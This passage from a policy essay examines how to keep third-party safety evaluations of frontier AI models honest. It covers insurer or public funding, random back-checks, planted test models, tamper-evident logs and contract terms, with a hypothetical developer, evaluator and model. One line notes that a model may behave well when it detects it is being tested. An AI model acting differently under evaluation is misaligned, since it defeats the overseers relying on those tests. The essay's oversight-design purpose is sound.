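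Defenders can answer that a verifier would lose its licence if it approved dangerous models. Scholl replies that the rating agencies faced no serious penalty for years, while an agency that refused to go along would have lost business immediately. The government could keep licensing verifiers but assign them by lottery, so that developers couldn't shop around. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose, although its conflict-of-interest rules might limit that choice.

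### Insurers

The Institute for Law & AI article would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake. Suppose Tarn needs a $500 million policy. If a lenient evaluator leads the insurer to put the yearly chance of a full claim at 1% when it is 2%, the insurer undercharges by $5 million a year. The insurer would be willing to pay $400,000 for an honest evaluation, and would choose the evaluator itself.

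Insurers also have reasons to make their customers safer. Another article from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, argues that lower risks mean cheaper policies, which attract customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out on any claim it helps to prevent. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

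However, insurers may know too little to do this. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety measures customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. An insurance requirement would therefore have to give insurers a right to inspect.

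Insurance also works better for ordinary harm than for catastrophe. If T3 sorts a patient's message wrongly and the patient sues, the insurer pays the whole claim. If T3 helps cause $50 billion of damage, an insurer with a $500 million policy pays 1% of it and has little reason to worry about the rest.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, though they do not endorse it. The Decoder reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that Brundage's own institute has taken money from an AI insurance company and from employees of AI developers. Brundage wants evaluators to disclose this sort of tie, though it does not make the suggestion about insurers wrong.

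### Public bodies

A government examiner does not depend on Tarn for repeat business. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the US government test models and inspect safety practices at every large developer from the start. It would let licensed private verifiers assist later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. A government body could have a legal right to enter and could act on the dangers it finds. Britain has shown that a government can build the expertise, since its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

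Most governments are far behind the private sector in computing power and AI expertise. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The US government's own testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers.

Public examiners can be corrupt too. The FDA chemist in the generic drug scandal took bribes, and members of Congress lobbied the agency over ReGen's knee device. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals may also be reluctant to hear bad news about them.

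For tests of catastrophic risk, the most promising arrangement seems to be one in which a public body runs the lottery and the back-checks, private firms do most of the testing, and a levy on developers pays for it. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it needs fewer government experts than full public examination. Insurers could choose the evaluators for ordinary business uses, where a policy can cover the likely losses.

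### Back-checks

None of these arrangements removes the need to check the evaluator. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of a back-check that would expose any falsehood. An evaluator who falsifies one report has a 90% chance of escaping detection. One who falsifies 20 has about a 12% chance of escaping every time (0.9^20), and so about an 88% chance of being caught at least once. If back-checks recognised only half of the false reports they examined, the chance of being caught would fall to about 64%.

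These odds deter habitual cheating better than they deter a single large bribe. If Oxbow's lead evaluator would lose $1 million in future earnings if caught, a 10% risk means an average loss of $100,000, which is less than the $150,000 bribe. At the 20% rate used in Gujarat, the average loss is $200,000, which is more than the bribe. The authority could vary the rate by repeating every evaluation of catastrophic risk and one in ten of the rest.

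A back-check exposes an evaluator who invented scores or skipped tests, but it misses a swapped model if Tarn sends the same cautious version to both firms. The second firm should therefore also test T3 through an ordinary customer account that Tarn cannot recognise. Even then, the back-check will miss dangers that neither firm's methods can find, and T3 may behave well for both firms if it detects their tests.

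### Cases with known answers

The authority can also give evaluators a test whose answer it already knows. It could have a laboratory train a model to carry out one kind of cyberattack, then send the model to Oxbow as an ordinary job. To check a grader, it could mix 30 replies that experts have judged harmful into the 2,000 from T3. A grader that misses one harmful reply in ten would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time.

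Testing evaluators with a planted model reveals careless evaluators and broken graders, including faults no human is to blame for. It doesn't detect a bribe to favor one client. For example, Oxbow's lead evaluator could test the planted model honestly and cheat only for Tarn.

To check developers in a similar way, Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding marked items among the test questions, so that evaluators can later detect whether a developer has trained its model on them.

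### Fixed versions and records that show tampering

An automated grader needs a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Before the tests begin, Oxbow can compute digital fingerprints of the grader's files and T3's files. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry in the test log then contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, and every evening Oxbow sends the latest fingerprint to the authority. If an engineer later deletes a failed run from mid-March, the log no longer matches the authority's copies.

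Such a log reveals whether someone altered scores or changed the grader halfway through, but not whether the first entry was true or which tests nobody ran. A bribed evaluator could stop at the first low score and leave a log that shows no tampering. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. If Oxbow had registered 40 attacks and run 25, the authority would know which 15 to ask about. But a bribed evaluator could still register 40 weak attacks, so another expert should read the plan first.

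### Reporting directly to the regulator

If Oxbow sends its full report to the regulator and Tarn at the same time, Tarn cannot withhold it or remove the worst findings. But the regulator will not learn what Oxbow left out to stay on good terms with Tarn. Gujarat's auditors already sent their reports to the regulator as well as the factory, so sending reports to both does little if nobody checks whether they are true.

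The public version may still need cuts, since a detailed account of how T3 helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that an independent security expert decide what to withhold. The published report would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for the cuts and any serious disagreement with the company. This would be much better than letting Tarn make the cuts, because a company can easily describe an embarrassing finding as a dangerous one.

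### Protection for people who speak up

No test of T3 would reveal a payment made through a consultancy. But a junior tester at Oxbow might notice that the lead evaluator kept cancelling the hardest tests, and somebody in Tarn's accounts department might wonder about the $150,000. Both need legal protection against dismissal and a confidential way to reach the authority. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, one of the three researchers wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

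Such protection offers the best chance of discovering bribes, threats and deliberate deception. It does not help when nobody realises anything is wrong, as with slow capture or a grader with a hidden fault. A resentful employee can make a false accusation, so a report should start an inquiry or a back-check but should not end a clearance by itself.

### Contract terms that settle validity in advance

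Most AI clearances today are private documents, so the parties can agree in advance what will happen if an evaluation goes wrong. Now is a good time to agree on this, because the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of December.

Suspension should depend on events that are easy to verify. If the contract suspended the clearance for "corruption", Tarn and Oxbow could argue for a year about whether a consulting fee was corrupt. If it applied to any undisclosed payment above $1,000 to a member of the evaluation team from someone with an interest in T3, a bank record would usually settle the matter. The contract could name an arbitrator to confirm within five working days that the event had happened. A set of terms for Tarn and Oxbow might look like this:

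| Event | What happens to the clearance | Who retests | Who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed payment to the evaluation team | Suspended for eight weeks | A firm drawn by lot from a list agreed at signing | Oxbow, sharing the cost with Tarn if anyone at Tarn was involved |
| The version tested is not the version on sale | Suspended until someone tests the version on sale | Oxbow, unless it knew about the difference | Tarn |
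| Fault in the grader | Stands for five days while Oxbow regrades the saved replies, then suspended if the work is unfinished | Oxbow, after another firm approves the repair | Oxbow |
| A back-check finds a serious danger that the report missed | Suspended for the affected uses | A third firm with different methods | Tarn if Oxbow followed the registered plan, otherwise Oxbow |
| Tarn refuses access or punishes staff who helped Oxbow | Suspended until the arbitrator is satisfied that Tarn has put it right | Oxbow, for any tests that this affected | Tarn |
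| Tarn releases a new version | Does not cover the new version | Oxbow | Tarn |

The money for a second evaluation has to be available before anyone knows who is at fault. Tarn could deposit it, perhaps $400,000, with an independent account holder when it signs. The second firm could then start at once, and the arbitrator could decide later whether Oxbow must repay Tarn. Oxbow should put up a bond, since it might be insolvent by then.

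The contract should also end the clearance if no new report arrives within the eight weeks. Otherwise, Tarn could keep the clearance by delaying. The arbitrator could allow one extension of four weeks if the second firm caused the delay. If Tarn has deleted the tested version or Oxbow has lost its logs, the second firm should treat the missing evidence as unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for companies that refuse access without a good reason.

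If Tarn's executive bribed someone at Oxbow to win favourable terms, Oxbow's owners might try to cancel the whole contract, including the promise of a second evaluation. The contract should therefore state that the arbitrator keeps its powers if the contract is cancelled. In Nigeria's case against P&ID, the arbitrators could still rule on a gas contract that P&ID had obtained by bribery. A separate agreement with the account holder would likewise protect the deposit.

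These terms bind only Tarn and Oxbow, so the hospital group needs its own terms in its contract for T3. Tarn should have to tell the group about any suspension within four business days. The group should then be able to stop paying for the affected uses, and to end the contract without a penalty if the clearance ends. The group's patients sign neither contract, so they would still have to rely on the law.

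Tarn and Oxbow have little reason to write strict terms against themselves. According to The Decoder, Brundage believes that large business customers and insurers may start to insist on audits. They could insist on these terms too, but that would be hard while most developers negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator. If an industry body published a standard contract, the hospital group would only have to ask Tarn which clauses it had changed.
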